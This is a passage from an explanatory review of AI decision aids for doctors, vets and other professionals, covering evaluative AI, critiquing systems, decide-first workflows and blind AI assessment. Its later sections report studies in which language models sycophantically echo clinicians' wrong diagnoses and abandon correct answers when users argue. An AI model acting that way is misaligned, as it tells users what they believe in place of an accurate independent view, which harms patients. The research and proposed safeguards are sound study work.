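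Le and colleagues gave the same houses to 95 other people and asked them to explain their answers. Those who saw evidence for every price mentioned the evidence more often than the others did. They also noticed when two prices had similar support. One person wrote that low and medium both looked viable, and others settled such ties by using their own view of which features mattered. For one house, all the evidence favoured "medium" and everybody chose it, but the true price was high.

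That house shows that a tool can mislead people without recommending anything. The three price classes were equally common in the model's training data, so the model's prediction was the price with the largest total weight of evidence, and anyone could find the prediction by adding up the bars. When there are only three options and the evidence for one is clearly stronger, showing the evidence for all of them comes close to recommending that one.

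### Evidence on request, and no gain

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested the idea on 375 people in Germany and found no improvement. Each participant read 20 characteristics of four people, one person at a time, and estimated the probability that each earned more than the median income. Participants received £3 plus up to £6 more for accuracy. The AI was a simple statistical model that was right about 15 of the 20 people in the pool.

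In the evaluative group, two buttons sat below the characteristics, one for evidence in favour of a high income and one for evidence against. Evidence appeared only when the participant clicked. The other groups were given either no AI assistance, the AI's estimated probability, the evidence from the start, or both the estimate and the evidence.

| What participants saw | People | Brier score (lower is better) | Seconds per estimate |
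|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| AI's estimate | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence from the start | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| AI's estimate and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in score are not statistically significant, so the evaluative group may have come last by chance. But the figures show no sign of a benefit. Someone who left the slider at its starting point of 50% would have scored 0.25.

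Kornowicz concludes that people engaged with the evidence only superficially, but the click records suggest more engagement than that. Of the 91 people in the evaluative group, 57 opened both kinds of evidence in all four rounds, and the group spent about ten seconds longer on each estimate than people without AI. What participants wrote afterwards about their decisions supports the conclusion better. Among those without AI, 92% mentioned at least one characteristic of the people they had judged, compared with 55% in the evaluative group. The evidence may have replaced some of their own thinking about the case, which is what evaluative AI is meant to prevent. They may also have mentioned characteristics less often because they could write about the AI instead.

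The two experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to name one cause:

- Le and colleagues' participants chose which price to examine, but some evidence was on the screen from the start. Kornowicz's evaluative group saw none until they clicked.
- Le and colleagues compared their design with other kinds of AI help. Kornowicz also had a group without any AI, and it did nearly as well as the model itself (0.200 against 0.178), so there was little to gain from the model.
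- Le and colleagues' participants made 12 decisions with six features each, and Kornowicz's made four decisions with 20 features each, for a larger bonus per decision.
- Kornowicz added written descriptions to the bar charts, because people in a pretest had found the charts hard to understand.

The models' error rates may matter most. Le and colleagues' model was wrong on half the houses, and Kornowicz's was wrong on a quarter of the people in his pool. The calculation above suggests that evidence beats a recommendation only when the AI is wrong more than about 24% of the time. If so, the two should have worked about equally well in Kornowicz's experiment. The calculation is too rough to settle this, since the tasks and measures differ. Kornowicz also designed his experiment to detect a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a small one.

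His task also had only two possible answers. Evidence against a high income was evidence for a low one, so participants had no third possibility to overlook. If a participant had opened only one side, the clicks might have shown which answer they favored, but most opened both sides within a few seconds.

### Responding to the user's own work

Software that starts from the user's answer is much older than evaluative AI. Engineers call it a *critiquing system*, or critic. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, describes a critic as a program that takes a problem and the user's partial or finished solution, then critiques the solution. A critic can work with limited knowledge, because finding a mistake in one step doesn't require solving the whole problem. The centre therefore considers critics suitable for open-ended work, where nobody can program in everything relevant, and for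 users who don't want to hand over the decision.

Blood banking was an early test case. Before a transfusion, a medical technologist must find out which antibodies a patient's blood contains, because some could destroy the donated cells. The technologist mixes the patient's serum with red cells of known types, sees which ones react, and rules out antibodies that don't fit the pattern. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) compared technologists who had a critic with those who had no decision support. Across four cases, those with the critic misdiagnosed significantly less often (p < 0.000005). They also tended to do better on a case that the program's knowledge didn't fully cover. On such cases, people who use partly automated systems often can't recover from the software's faulty reasoning.

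That comparison shows that the critic beat having no help, but another kind of help might have done as well. A pilot study by the same group, *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020), compared two kinds of help with 32 technologists. The computer either completed parts of the analysis when the technologist asked, or monitored the technologist's own analysis and critiqued it. The first role led to 29% more errors than the second. The study was small, and the relative figure doesn't show how common errors were. The journal's online version dates from 2020, but the design looks contemporary with AIDA.

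Blood bank technologists rule antibodies in and out as part of their job. If they do this on the screen, a critiquing program can track which antibodies they are still considering without asking an extra question. If a technologist rules out an antibody because of a single doubtful reaction, the program can display an objection before the mistake affects the next step, while the technologist still remembers the reason for the decision and can judge whether the objection is fair.

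Most professional work leaves few traces of the options a person is considering. A doctor's options stay in their head until they write down a diagnosis, so software has to ask for them. The tool in *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) asks with a menu. The user uploads a close-up photograph of a skin lesion and picks one of seven diagnoses. For each of several visual features, the tool then marks where the feature appears, shows five other images with the same feature, and displays how strongly it counts for or against the chosen diagnosis. A user who picks melanoma, reads the evidence and stops will see nothing about the other six diagnoses, and the tool will have only one of the options that person is considering. The models behind the tool classified 140 test images about as well as the ordinary neural networks they are based on. Le and colleagues didn't test the tool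 with users.

Holmberg and colleagues point to another design, the *Reflection Machine*, which generates questions from the data and the user's own analysis. It might ask the vet who has recorded heart failure what explains the fever. A question like this uses the first answer without criticising it or offering an alternative.

### Guessing what the user thinks

Asking users for their answer takes time and commits them to it. A tool can avoid both problems by predicting the answer instead. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, criticise ordinary explanations as "unilateral" because they justify the AI's choice without accounting for what the user knows or believes. They propose explaining the difference between the AI's choice and the one a person would probably make.

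For the dog, a unilateral explanation might be that fever suggests infection. If most vets who see an enlarged heart think of heart failure, a contrastive explanation would be that although the heart is large, infection would explain the fever and heart failure wouldn't. In an experiment with 628 people, those who got contrastive explanations became better at making the decisions on their own than those who got unilateral ones, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate.

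The result is more about learning than about weighing evidence, and the AI still recommended an answer. By Miller's standards, a contrastive explanation is a form of persuasion because it presents the user's likely option as a mistake to correct. An evaluative tool would also give the evidence for that option. A tool could predict the user's likely options and then show evidence for and against each, but this experiment didn't test that.

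A prediction about people in general is also often wrong about the individual user. Suppose that, of 100 vets who see this X-ray, 60 think of heart failure, 25 of infection, 10 of a tumour and 5 of bleeding. An explanation of why heart failure is unlikely suits the 60. The 25 who already agree with the AI read a rebuttal of something they didn't believe. The other 15 disagree with the AI for reasons the explanation doesn't address. Those 15 probably include some vets who are wrong, but also any who have noticed something that most vets and the AI have missed. A decide-first workflow exists to protect the judgment of this second group, whose views are also the hardest to predict.

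### The diagnosis that nobody listed

Asking users for their options gives the tool the ones they are considering, but users can't list options they haven't thought of. Suppose a doctor sees a breathless patient and lists influenza and pneumonia, but the patient has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lung, which can kill quickly and needs different treatment. The patient also has sharp pain on breathing in, low blood oxygen, and a swollen calf, where the clot formed.

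The table gives made-up rates at which each illness causes each finding. Its last two columns show the ratio used to calculate the weight of evidence for pneumonia, first against influenza alone and then against both other illnesses. A ratio above 1 supports pneumonia, and one below 1 counts against it. To keep the arithmetic short, the ratios are calculated as if the three illnesses were equally common among patients like this.

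| Finding | Influenza | Pneumonia | Embolism | Pneumonia against influenza | Pneumonia against both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp pain | 5% | 40% | 60% | 8 | 1.2 |
| Low blood oxygen | 10% | 40% | 80% | 4 | 0.9 |
| Swollen calf | 2% | 2% | 40% | 1 | 0.1 |

A tool that compares the listed options only with each other multiplies the ratios in the fifth column, assuming that the findings are independent. The result favors pneumonia over influenza by 32 to 1, leaving the doctor 97% sure of pneumonia. The swollen calf is the best clue to the embolism, but it doesn't affect the result because it is equally rare in both listed illnesses.

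Every number on this doctor's screen is correct for comparing pneumonia with influenza, but when all three illnesses are considered, the probability of an embolism is 98%. It would still be 85% if influenza and pneumonia were each ten times as common as embolism. The doctor might have been better off without the tool, because someone torn between two diagnoses is more likely to order a scan than someone who is 97% sure of one.

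The last column shows a partial fix, in which "not pneumonia" in the formula includes every illness the tool covers, even if the screen displays only the two the doctor listed. The low oxygen and the swollen calf then count against pneumonia, all three findings count heavily against influenza, and both diagnoses look poor to the doctor. But the screen still doesn't show which diagnosis would fit better. In Le and colleagues' house-price study, people who saw no clear winner often picked the price that seemed slightly better than the others, and a doctor who did the same would choose pneumonia.

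### Bringing the missing option in

A form could require users to list more options. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial had to list three diagnoses before choosing one. This helps if the right diagnosis is usually the next to come to mind. But the doctor with the breathless patient had already listed two, and the third might have been a wrong one, such as bronchitis.

Longer lists also have diminishing returns. Suppose the doctor's favourite diagnosis is right for 70 patients in 100, a list of two contains the right diagnosis for 82, and a list of three contains it for 88. If the tool gives evidence only on the listed diagnoses, and that evidence prompts no new ideas, a doctor who lists three can be right at most 88% of the time, even with perfect use of the evidence. If the AI alone is right 90% of the time, the doctor would do better to accept its answer every time.

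Miller cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists as a reason to doubt that considering many options is enough. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about every option didn't do much better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then tested it by looking for evidence against it.

A second repair would be to show the counter-evidence first. People who have made a choice tend to give more weight to whatever agrees with it, so it may help to put the objections where nobody can skip them. Le and colleagues showed evidence for and against together, and Kornowicz put the two side by side, so neither experiment tested the order. For the doctor, this repair depends on which diagnoses the tool compares. If it compares pneumonia only with influenza, no finding in the table counts against pneumonia, and there is nothing to show first. If it compares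 pneumonia with every other diagnosis it covers, the swollen calf goes to the top of the screen, and a doctor who has to account for it may well think of a clot.

A tool can also look for findings that none of the listed options explains. A likelihood ratio can't identify these, because it only compares the options with each other. The tool would instead have to check how common the finding is under each option. It would flag a swollen calf, for example, because only 2% of patients with either illness have one. The flag would show the doctor that the list may be missing a diagnosis without suggesting one, so the doctor stays in control and has no advice to follow blindly. This method would also produce many false alarms, since patients often have minor findings unrelated to their visit, such as swelling from an old ankle injury.

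The most direct fix for an incomplete list is to add the strongest option the user left out. Suppose a doctor lists two diagnoses per case and the right one is missing in 18 of 100 cases. In 12 of those 18, the tool's top candidate outside the doctor's list is right. Adding that candidate every time raises the highest possible accuracy from 82% to 94%, but 88 of the 100 additions are wrong, and doctors may learn to skip them. If the tool added an option only when it rated that option above everything on the doctor's list, it might make 25 additions and be right in 10. The highest possible accuracy would fall slightly, to 92%, but 40% of the additions would be right instead of 12%, so doctors would have more reason to read them.

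The strongest option need not be the most likely one. Missing a clot does far more harm than considering a harmless illness too late, so a medical tool might add an option with a 10% probability if it is dangerous and treatable. The safety net in German breast screening had a similarly low hit rate, but radiologists accepted nearly half of its alerts.

If a tool adds only the option it rates most likely, users will soon work out that this option is its recommendation, which brings back all the problems Miller sees in recommendations. His own proposals avoid this to some extent. A tool can present a set of likely options without ranking them, as in his skin-lesion example, or it can wait until the user has chosen and offer several possible answers only if it strongly disagrees. He warns that showing a probability for each option could make people fixate on the most likely one.

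In another of his suggestions, the doctor marks the findings that seem important and the tool shows which diagnoses they support, without using the doctor's list of diagnoses. A doctor who marked only the chest pain and the low oxygen would see embolism among the candidates, because both are even more common with embolism than with pneumonia. This helps a doctor who has noticed the right findings and drawn the wrong conclusion, but not one who has ignored the finding that matters. It also depends on the tool's list of illnesses being complete.

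### A committed answer followed by evidence

None of the experiments described here isolates the effect of having people commit to a first answer and then giving them evidence about it instead of a recommendation. Le and colleagues and Kornowicz didn't collect first answers. The blood-bank critic responded to the technologists' own work, but Guerlain and colleagues compared it with no help or with a computer that did some of the work, never with the same evidence given to people who hadn't started. Buçinca and colleagues predicted people's answers instead of asking for them.

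Two recent experiments come closer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the doctors who decided first got the AI's criticism of their reasoning together with its own diagnoses, so the effects of the two can't be separated. Reicherts and colleagues' investment assistant asked people for their reasons and responded to them, but the experiment tested these two steps only together.

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see evidence could help or hurt. It gives the tool something specific to respond to, and the blood-bank studies suggest that people make good use of comments on their own work. But committing also makes people favour evidence on their own side, and an aid that presents evidence for and against would give them plenty of it. Holmberg and colleagues' objection to showing recommendations after people decide might apply equally to showing evidence after they decide.

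A direct test would need at least four groups. Half of the participants would give a first answer and half would not, and within each half, some would then see a recommendation and others the evidence for every option. The test would show whether giving a first answer increases or reduces the benefit of evidence over a recommendation. Le and colleagues needed about 200 people to detect that benefit. Detecting a change of the same size in it would take about 800, because the test would have to compare two differences.

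## What happens when the AI is shown the user's answer

Programs that read mammograms or X-rays receive only the image, so their output can't depend on what the radiologist has already decided. A language model's output can depend on any text it is given, including the user's own answer. If a doctor decides first and then pastes both the case and their answer into a chatbot, it may repeat that answer, and the doctor may mistake this for a second opinion.

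### The doctor's diagnoses in the AI's list

In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors in the decide-first group pasted in the case along with their three diagnoses. The model had instructions to analyse the case by itself "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input information". The researcher who ran the sessions saw signs in the transcripts that the model wasn't doing this, so the team checked.

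The researchers drew 58 cases at random, 29 from each group, all about two of the trial's six patients. For each diagnosis a doctor gave, GPT-4o judged whether the AI's list of five contained the same diagnosis or an equivalent one. Doctors in the AI-first group hadn't written anything before they saw the AI's list, so the researchers compared those lists with the first answers of doctors in the decide-first group. The 3% below is therefore an estimate of how often a list made without any doctor's input happens to include all three of a doctor's diagnoses.

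| The AI's list contained | AI had the doctor's answer | AI had only the case |
|---|---|---|
| All three of the doctor's diagnoses | 48% | 3% |
| All the doctor's next steps | 52% | 24% |

A gap of 14 cases to one is too big to be luck, but the AI may not have been copying in all 14. The doctors had also pasted in their evidence for and against each diagnosis, and a good argument is a legitimate reason to add a diagnosis to a list. The AI was going to critique the doctor's diagnoses next, so it may have listed them in order to discuss them. It may also have reused the doctor's wording, which would make matches easier for GPT-4o to spot. The check covered only two patients and was prompted by a pattern that someone had already noticed in the same transcripts.

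Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) removed some of these doubts in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They reran the trial's cases on GPT-4o, 20 times for each doctor's submission, with and without the submission in the prompt. The AI's list shared at least three diagnoses with the doctor's in 8.3% of runs without the submission and 79.4% of runs with it. They compared the AI's output with the same doctor's list in both conditions, so the rise must come from showing the model the submission. It could still reflect persuasion by the doctor's reasons, or shared wording.

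The overlap can do harm when the doctor is wrong. In 25 submissions, the doctor had missed both the correct diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it. For one patient, GPT-4o included the correct diagnosis in 90% of its lists when working alone, but in 2% after reading submissions that left the diagnosis out. For a second patient, the figure fell from 100% to 78%, and for three others it stayed at 100%.

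Lopez and colleagues then tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They wrote an answer for an imaginary clinician who missed the right diagnosis and recommended poor next steps. Reading it made the models 5.4 percentage points less likely, on average, to include the right diagnosis. GPT-4o, the oldest of the OpenAI models tested, lost 29.8 points. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without extended reasoning and 1.7 to 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings, and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. So the problem was much smaller in the best models of late 2025 than in the kind of model the trial used, but 14 of the 21 versions still got significantly worse.

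### Flattery or evidence?

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. Everett and colleagues link it to training chatbots on human ratings, which rewards agreement because people tend to rate it highly.

Measurements of sycophancy vary widely with the method. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) collects several from 2025. In one set of tests, users wrote "I believe the answer is X", where X was wrong. Models from seven families agreed 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Fanous and colleagues tested models on medical and mathematical questions and found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but the models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7%. The smaller figure matters more to someone who wants a second opinion, because the larger one includes cases where the model moved to a correct answer.

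A model may also share the user's wrong belief before the user states it, so *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) compares each model's answers to the same questions with and without the user stating that belief. Without extended reasoning, DeepSeek switched most often from a correct answer to the user's wrong one, at a rate of 12.1%. Models changed their answers more readily when they had been uncertain. With reasoning on, Qwen changed 56.1% of its uncertain answers to the user's wrong one, and Doubao changed 39.8%. The share-price experiments found that people also switch more readily when they are unsure. For a doctor, this means the AI is most likely to echo them on hard cases, where they most need an independent view.

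Models that shift towards a user's answer may not be trying to please the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models often shift towards a claim in the prompt whether or not it is presented as the user's own belief. When the prompt also contains a contradicting claim from a supposedly reliable source, the answer matches the source more often than the user. On this account, the model treats the user's opinion like other text in the prompt, as information about the answer.

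*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two forms of sycophancy, using 13 checkpoints of open models saved at different stages of training. Every base model, trained only to predict text, already moved towards claims in the prompt. Abandoning an answer when the user objected was largely absent from base models but appeared in every model that had been further trained to be an assistant.

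In a decide-first workflow, the first behaviour can affect the AI's opening answer if the prompt includes the doctor's answer, and the second can affect its later replies when the doctor pushes back. Hiding the doctor's answer at the start prevents only the first.

If models treat the user's answer as evidence, it also makes sense that telling them to ignore it works badly. A language model processes the entire prompt before it produces the first word of its reply, so even when it is told to analyse the case first, it has already processed the doctor's diagnoses. In the tests on Chinese models, an instruction against sycophancy didn't make DeepSeek or Doubao more accurate. Telling the model that the evidence is weak should work better, and it did when Lopez and colleagues added a statement before the clinician's answer saying that the clinician wasn't confident in it. GPT-5 included the right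 diagnosis in 75.5% of its lists when working alone and 65.1% after reading the misleading answer. The statement closed that gap without reducing the benefit of good answers.

The system could automatically generate such a statement of doubt from the confidence rating given with the first answer. However, the experiment attached the same doubt to good and bad answers, so it doesn't show whether passing on a doctor's real confidence would help. If a doctor were confident but wrong, the AI would presumably echo the answer as strongly as if no doubt had been expressed.

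### What agreement is worth

In the running example of yes-or-no cases, the user is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. When they answer independently, they agree on 62 cases in 100, and 90% of the answers they agree on are right.

Now suppose that the AI copies the user's answer 40% of the time, regardless of the case, and answers independently the rest of the time. They agree on all 40 of the copied cases and on 62% of the other 60, which makes 77.2. The agreed answer is right on 70% of the copied cases and 56% of the others, which makes 28 + 33.6 = 61.6. The chance that an agreed answer is right is therefore

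$$\frac{61.6}{77.2}\approx 80\%$$

For a user with accuracy $h$, an AI with accuracy $a$ and a copying rate $c$, the formula is

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{agree})=\frac{c\,h+(1-c)\,h\,a}{c+(1-c)\,[\,h\,a+(1-h)(1-a)\,]}$$

The table shows what happens per 100 cases as copying increases.

| AI copies the user | AI's accuracy | Cases where they agree | Agreed answers that are right | User's mistakes the AI contradicts | User's mistakes the AI confirms |
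|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 62 | 90% | 24 | 6 |
| 20% of the time | 78% | 70 | 84% | 19 | 11 |
| 40% of the time | 76% | 77 | 80% | 14 | 16 |
| Always | 70% | 100 | 70% | 0 | 30 |

At a copying rate of 40%, the AI's accuracy falls by only four points, which a developer could easily miss, but the AI confirms 16 of the user's 30 mistakes instead of 6. When it disagrees, it is still right 63% of the time, so a user who looks only at the disagreements won't notice the problem, which is entirely in the cases where the AI and the user agree.

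In the earlier example of the vet whose AI tool stayed silent, the vet and the tool had both misread the same shadow on the X-ray. Copying the vet's answer is worse in one respect, because the vet's mistake causes the tool's. The more cases the vet gets wrong, the more wrong answers the tool confirms.

A clinic can measure copying by running the AI on past cases twice, once with the user's answer in the prompt and once without. If agreement is 62% without and 77.2% with, the copying rate is

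$$c=\frac{0.772-0.62}{1-0.62}=0.4$$

Counting every extra agreement as copying would overstate the problem if the user's notes contained facts the AI needed. A clinic could reduce that risk by including the facts in both prompts and the diagnosis in only one.

### When the user's answer improves the AI's

Showing a model people's answers may also improve its own. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Lam and colleagues gave five language models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, 35 consecutive case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. Resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) listed their own diagnoses for the same cases. When the researchers gave the models the pooled lists of several physicians, the models ranked the correct diagnosis first more often and were more likely to include it in their lists at all.

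A decide-first tool receives only one person's answer, and showing a model one physician's list sometimes raised its accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Several physicians together are more likely to name the right diagnosis, and they partly make up for one another's blind spots. A model could gain from a pooled list just by copying from it.

When Lopez and colleagues gave models an expert's list of possible diagnoses, all 21 versions included the right diagnosis more often, by 20.4 points on average. But the expert's list always contained the right diagnosis, and they too say they can't tell how much of the gain came from better reasoning and how much from repetition. The models also put the right diagnosis first more often, which is better evidence of reasoning because they had to pick it out of the expert's alternatives. Even so, an expert's list of five or six plausible diagnoses leaves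 a model far fewer to choose from.

How far should an AI move towards the user? If it is 80% sure on every case and the user is right 70% of the time, Bayes' rule gives a clear answer when they disagree. The AI's own answer starts with odds of 4 to 1, and the user's disagreement multiplies these by 3/7:

$$4\times\frac{3}{7}=\frac{12}{7}$$

The AI's answer is still more likely to be correct, at 63%, so the AI should express less confidence but never switch to the user's answer. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, earlier research found that models move further towards users' beliefs than Bayes' rule allows.

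An AI whose confidence varies can gain accuracy by switching, though. Suppose it is 95% accurate on half the cases and 65% accurate on the other half, and can tell which is which. Its overall accuracy is still 80%. If it adopts the user's answer on the weaker half, its accuracy rises to 70% there and 82.5% overall. But its agreement with the user becomes less informative. The two now agree on 84 cases in 100, and the agreed answer is right in only 81% of those, compared with 90% when the AI answered alone.

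Lam and colleagues' result and the worry about copying are compatible, and designers don't have to choose between accuracy and independent answers. If the AI answers without seeing the user's answer and shows its confidence, the user can follow it on the cases where it is 95% accurate and keep their own answer on the rest. That also gives 82.5% accuracy, and the AI's agreement is still evidence that the user is right.

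Software can also combine independent answers. Researchers combined 40,762 lists of diagnoses by physicians with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Mixed groups of physicians and models outperformed groups of either kind alone, which the researchers attributed to physicians and models making different kinds of mistakes. A model that has read the physician's list is likely to make more of the same mistakes as the physician.

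### Letting the AI answer blind

A *blind AI assessment* is an AI answer produced without access to the user's answer. In a decide-first workflow it takes four steps:

1. The user records a first answer, and the software keeps it out of anything that the AI can read.
2. The AI receives only the case and produces its diagnoses, with its confidence in each. This can happen while the user is still thinking, so it needn't add any waiting time.
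3. The software stores the AI's answer so that nothing later in the conversation can change it.
4. In a second pass, a separate request gives the AI both stored answers and asks it to compare them. The user sees the comparison beside the AI's original answer, and then revises or keeps their own.

The system in Everett and colleagues' trial had a similar aim, but it did everything in one request and relied on an instruction to keep the two analyses separate. The blind version keeps them separate without relying on the model to follow instructions.

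Whether the AI's assessment is blind depends on the case information it receives. The trial used written cases that were the same for everyone. In ordinary practice the doctor often writes the summary, and a doctor who suspects heart failure will mention the swollen ankles and may leave out the fever. A referral that reads "query heart failure" reveals the doctor's preferred diagnosis. A blind assessment needs the original records and test results, or at least a summary written by someone who hasn't yet formed a view. Hiding everything the doctor writes would go too far, because the doctor may be the only one who has seen the patient. The software could pass on observations, such as a cough that gets worse at night, and hold back conclusions. Fingerprint examiners make a similar distinction when they record a print's features before comparing it with a suspect's.

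The second pass is risky because the AI sees the user's answer and may start to agree with it. Lopez and colleagues tested this by having each model pick a final diagnosis and then giving it a clinician's argument for a different one. The clinician argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had been wrong, and for a plausible wrong one if it had been right.

| Model | Switched to the right diagnosis | Switched to the wrong diagnosis |
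|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

These switch rates involve the same trade-off as the doctors' switch rates in earlier sections. GPT-4o changed its answer in response to almost any argument, so its final answer reflects little except the doctor's opinion. GPT-5 with reasoning kept most of its right answers, but also about three quarters of its wrong ones. In both cases the blind answer is worth keeping on the screen. It is the only independent opinion the user will get from a model that switches easily, and it lets the user see when an argument hasn't changed the answer of a model that rarely switches.

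How the user states the first answer may also matter. A wrong diagnosis was more persuasive to most models when it came with supporting reasons, but less persuasive to Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model gave up a correct answer 74% of the time when the clinician only asserted the wrong one, and 43% of the time when the clinician gave reasons. A form that collects the user's answer as a single click would pass on only the assertion, without the reasons that made this model less likely to give up a correct answer.

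Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians using pliable models get the AI's diagnoses before entering their own. Clinicians can do this without reading the AI's diagnoses until they have entered theirs, so the recommendation fits a decide-first workflow. Lopez and colleagues also warn, citing their overlap results, that echoing probably persists in workflows designed to keep the two analyses independent. But in those simulations, the model received the clinician's list in the same prompt as the case and was told not to imitate it. The results show that instructions fail to keep the analyses independent, but not how well actually separating them would work.

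The parts of the repair have been tested more than the whole. Researchers have measured how well models answer from the case alone (the blind answer) and how they respond to arguments afterwards. None of the studies described here gave one group of doctors a stored blind answer followed by a comparison, and another group a single combined response. The AI-first group in the trial got blind lists and scored about as well overall as the decide-first group, but those doctors saw the lists before forming a view. A proper test would have every doctor decide first and vary only whether the AI had seen the doctor's answer. It should report how often doctors corrected their mistakes, since accuracy alone can hide most of the harm.

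A simpler safeguard helps when the AI has already seen the clinician's answer. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Averaged across models, this cut the share of the clinician's potentially fatal suggestions that remained in the AI's output from 32.1% to 5.3%, while keeping 73.1% of an expert's helpful suggestions. It worked worst on Meta's Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, where 33.3% and 29.6% of the potentially fatal suggestions remained, because the filter keeps any suggestion that a model copies in most runs.

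### Knowing the options but not the favourite

A hypothesis-driven aid needs the user's list of options to give evidence on each one, but it doesn't need the user's preference. The vet with the coughing dog might enter heart failure, infection, a tumour and bleeding, and mark heart failure as the favourite. The software can withhold that mark from the AI, shuffle the four diagnoses, and prompt the AI for the evidence for and against each one.

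The wording of the request may matter too. *SWAY* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which sycophancy was substantially higher when the user's text wasn't phrased as a question, and higher still when it was in the first person. "What speaks for and against infection?" is therefore a safer prompt than "I think it's heart failure, but it could be infection." Those experiments didn't test option sets, and I know of no test that compares an aid that has been told which option the user favours with one that hasn't.

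Asking about each option in a separate request would go further, because what the AI wrote about heart failure couldn't then affect the evidence it gave about bleeding. But the AI also couldn't weigh the options against each other, and might describe a finding as strong support for bleeding without noting that it fits infection equally well. Asking about all the options in one request, and repeating it with the options in a different random order each time, would probably be a better compromise.

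Even an unmarked list influences the AI. In Lopez and colleagues' experiment, most models became less likely to name the true diagnosis after seeing an imaginary clinician's answer, largely because the answer left it out. The answer contained no rival favourite planted to replace it. If the vet's four options don't include the right one, an AI that starts from those four may never get to it.

The aid could avoid this by having the AI list candidate diagnoses from the case alone, before it sees the vet's. The software would then merge the two lists, remove duplicates and any sign of who proposed what, and ask for evidence on everything that remains. If the AI's list contains heart failure, infection, bleeding and a heart infection, the merged list has five entries. The AI can't tell which ones the vet proposed, and the vet gets evidence on a diagnosis they hadn't considered.

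The AI writes the evidence without being told which diagnosis the vet favours. Because the vet leans towards heart failure, the interface can then put the evidence against heart failure at the top of the screen.

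## Time, effort, acceptance and skill

Entering an answer or a list of options before seeing the AI's advice takes time and effort that an AI-first screen doesn't require. Users who find this tiresome may stop doing it properly. But answering first might help users maintain skills that they would lose by reading the AI's answers instead.

### How much longer it takes

Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in time when veterinary radiologists decided first, though they had expected it to slow them down substantially. The two groups averaged 189 and 191 seconds per X-ray, with medians of 152 and 139. Individual radiologists varied much more, from just over a minute per image to more than six. The reported standard errors imply a margin of error of about 80 seconds either way on the difference between the averages, so the study could have missed an extra minute per image. The decide-first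 group also often spent little time on the AI's figures once they appeared, which limited the added time but also meant they got little from the figures.

In Everett and colleagues' trial, decide-first cases took 688 seconds on average and AI-first cases 631. The 57-second gap could be due to chance (p = 0.11). It grew to 92 seconds (723 against 631, p = 0.016) when the researchers left out the six decide-first doctors who hadn't always followed the procedure. If those six did three or four cases each, like the rest of their group, they averaged about eight minutes a case, compared with 12 for the others.

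The 57-second figure is a better estimate of the delay in a hospital where some doctors took shortcuts. The 92-second figure is closer to the time added by following the procedure, but it is probably too high, because the researchers removed some fast doctors from one group and none from the other. An extra 92 seconds may be acceptable for a difficult diagnosis, but it would add about an hour for a radiologist with forty X-rays to read.

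In Swaroop and colleagues' alien puzzles, seeing the AI's advice before answering saved time only when people faced a countdown, which was also when they followed bad advice most often. So people in a hurry save the most time by not answering on their own first, but they may also be the ones who most need to.

### Whether people like it

The radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's advice had a lower opinion of the tool. Fogliato and colleagues asked the radiologists after each image whether the tool had been useful, and at the end had them rate statements about it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

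| | AI first | Decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which the AI was useful | 36% | 17% |
| It made me more accurate | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| It made me more confident | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| It made me faster | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| I would use it in my job | 4.2 | 3.2 |

With so few radiologists, most of these differences could be due to chance. The clearest difference is in perceived speed (p = 0.05), even though the measured times were about the same. Reopening an analysis that felt finished may seem slower than it is. The gap in usefulness widened from less than 10 percentage points on the first five images to as much as 30 on the last five.

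The low usefulness rating may be fair. The eight radiologists who decided first read 320 images between them, found the AI useful on about 54, and changed only 70 answers. Advice that comes after the work is done and rarely changes the result isn't much help, although it might have helped more if the radiologists had considered it more carefully.

In Everett and colleagues' trial, at least 95% of the doctors in each group said that they had enjoyed working with the AI, would use it in their daily job and had become more confident in their diagnoses, whichever order they used. Agreement this high can't show which workflow doctors prefer, but it does show that they don't always resent being asked to answer first. Perhaps they minded less than the radiologists because their AI responded with arguments instead of percentages.

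Liking a tool is also a poor sign that it protects people from its mistakes. In the 2021 meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues asked participants to rate how much they trusted the AI's suggestions and would like to use the system often. Those who gave higher ratings did worse on the meals where the AI was wrong. This is partly expected, since people who trust an AI more are more likely to accept its wrong suggestions. The result doesn't prove that making an interface unpleasant improves decisions.

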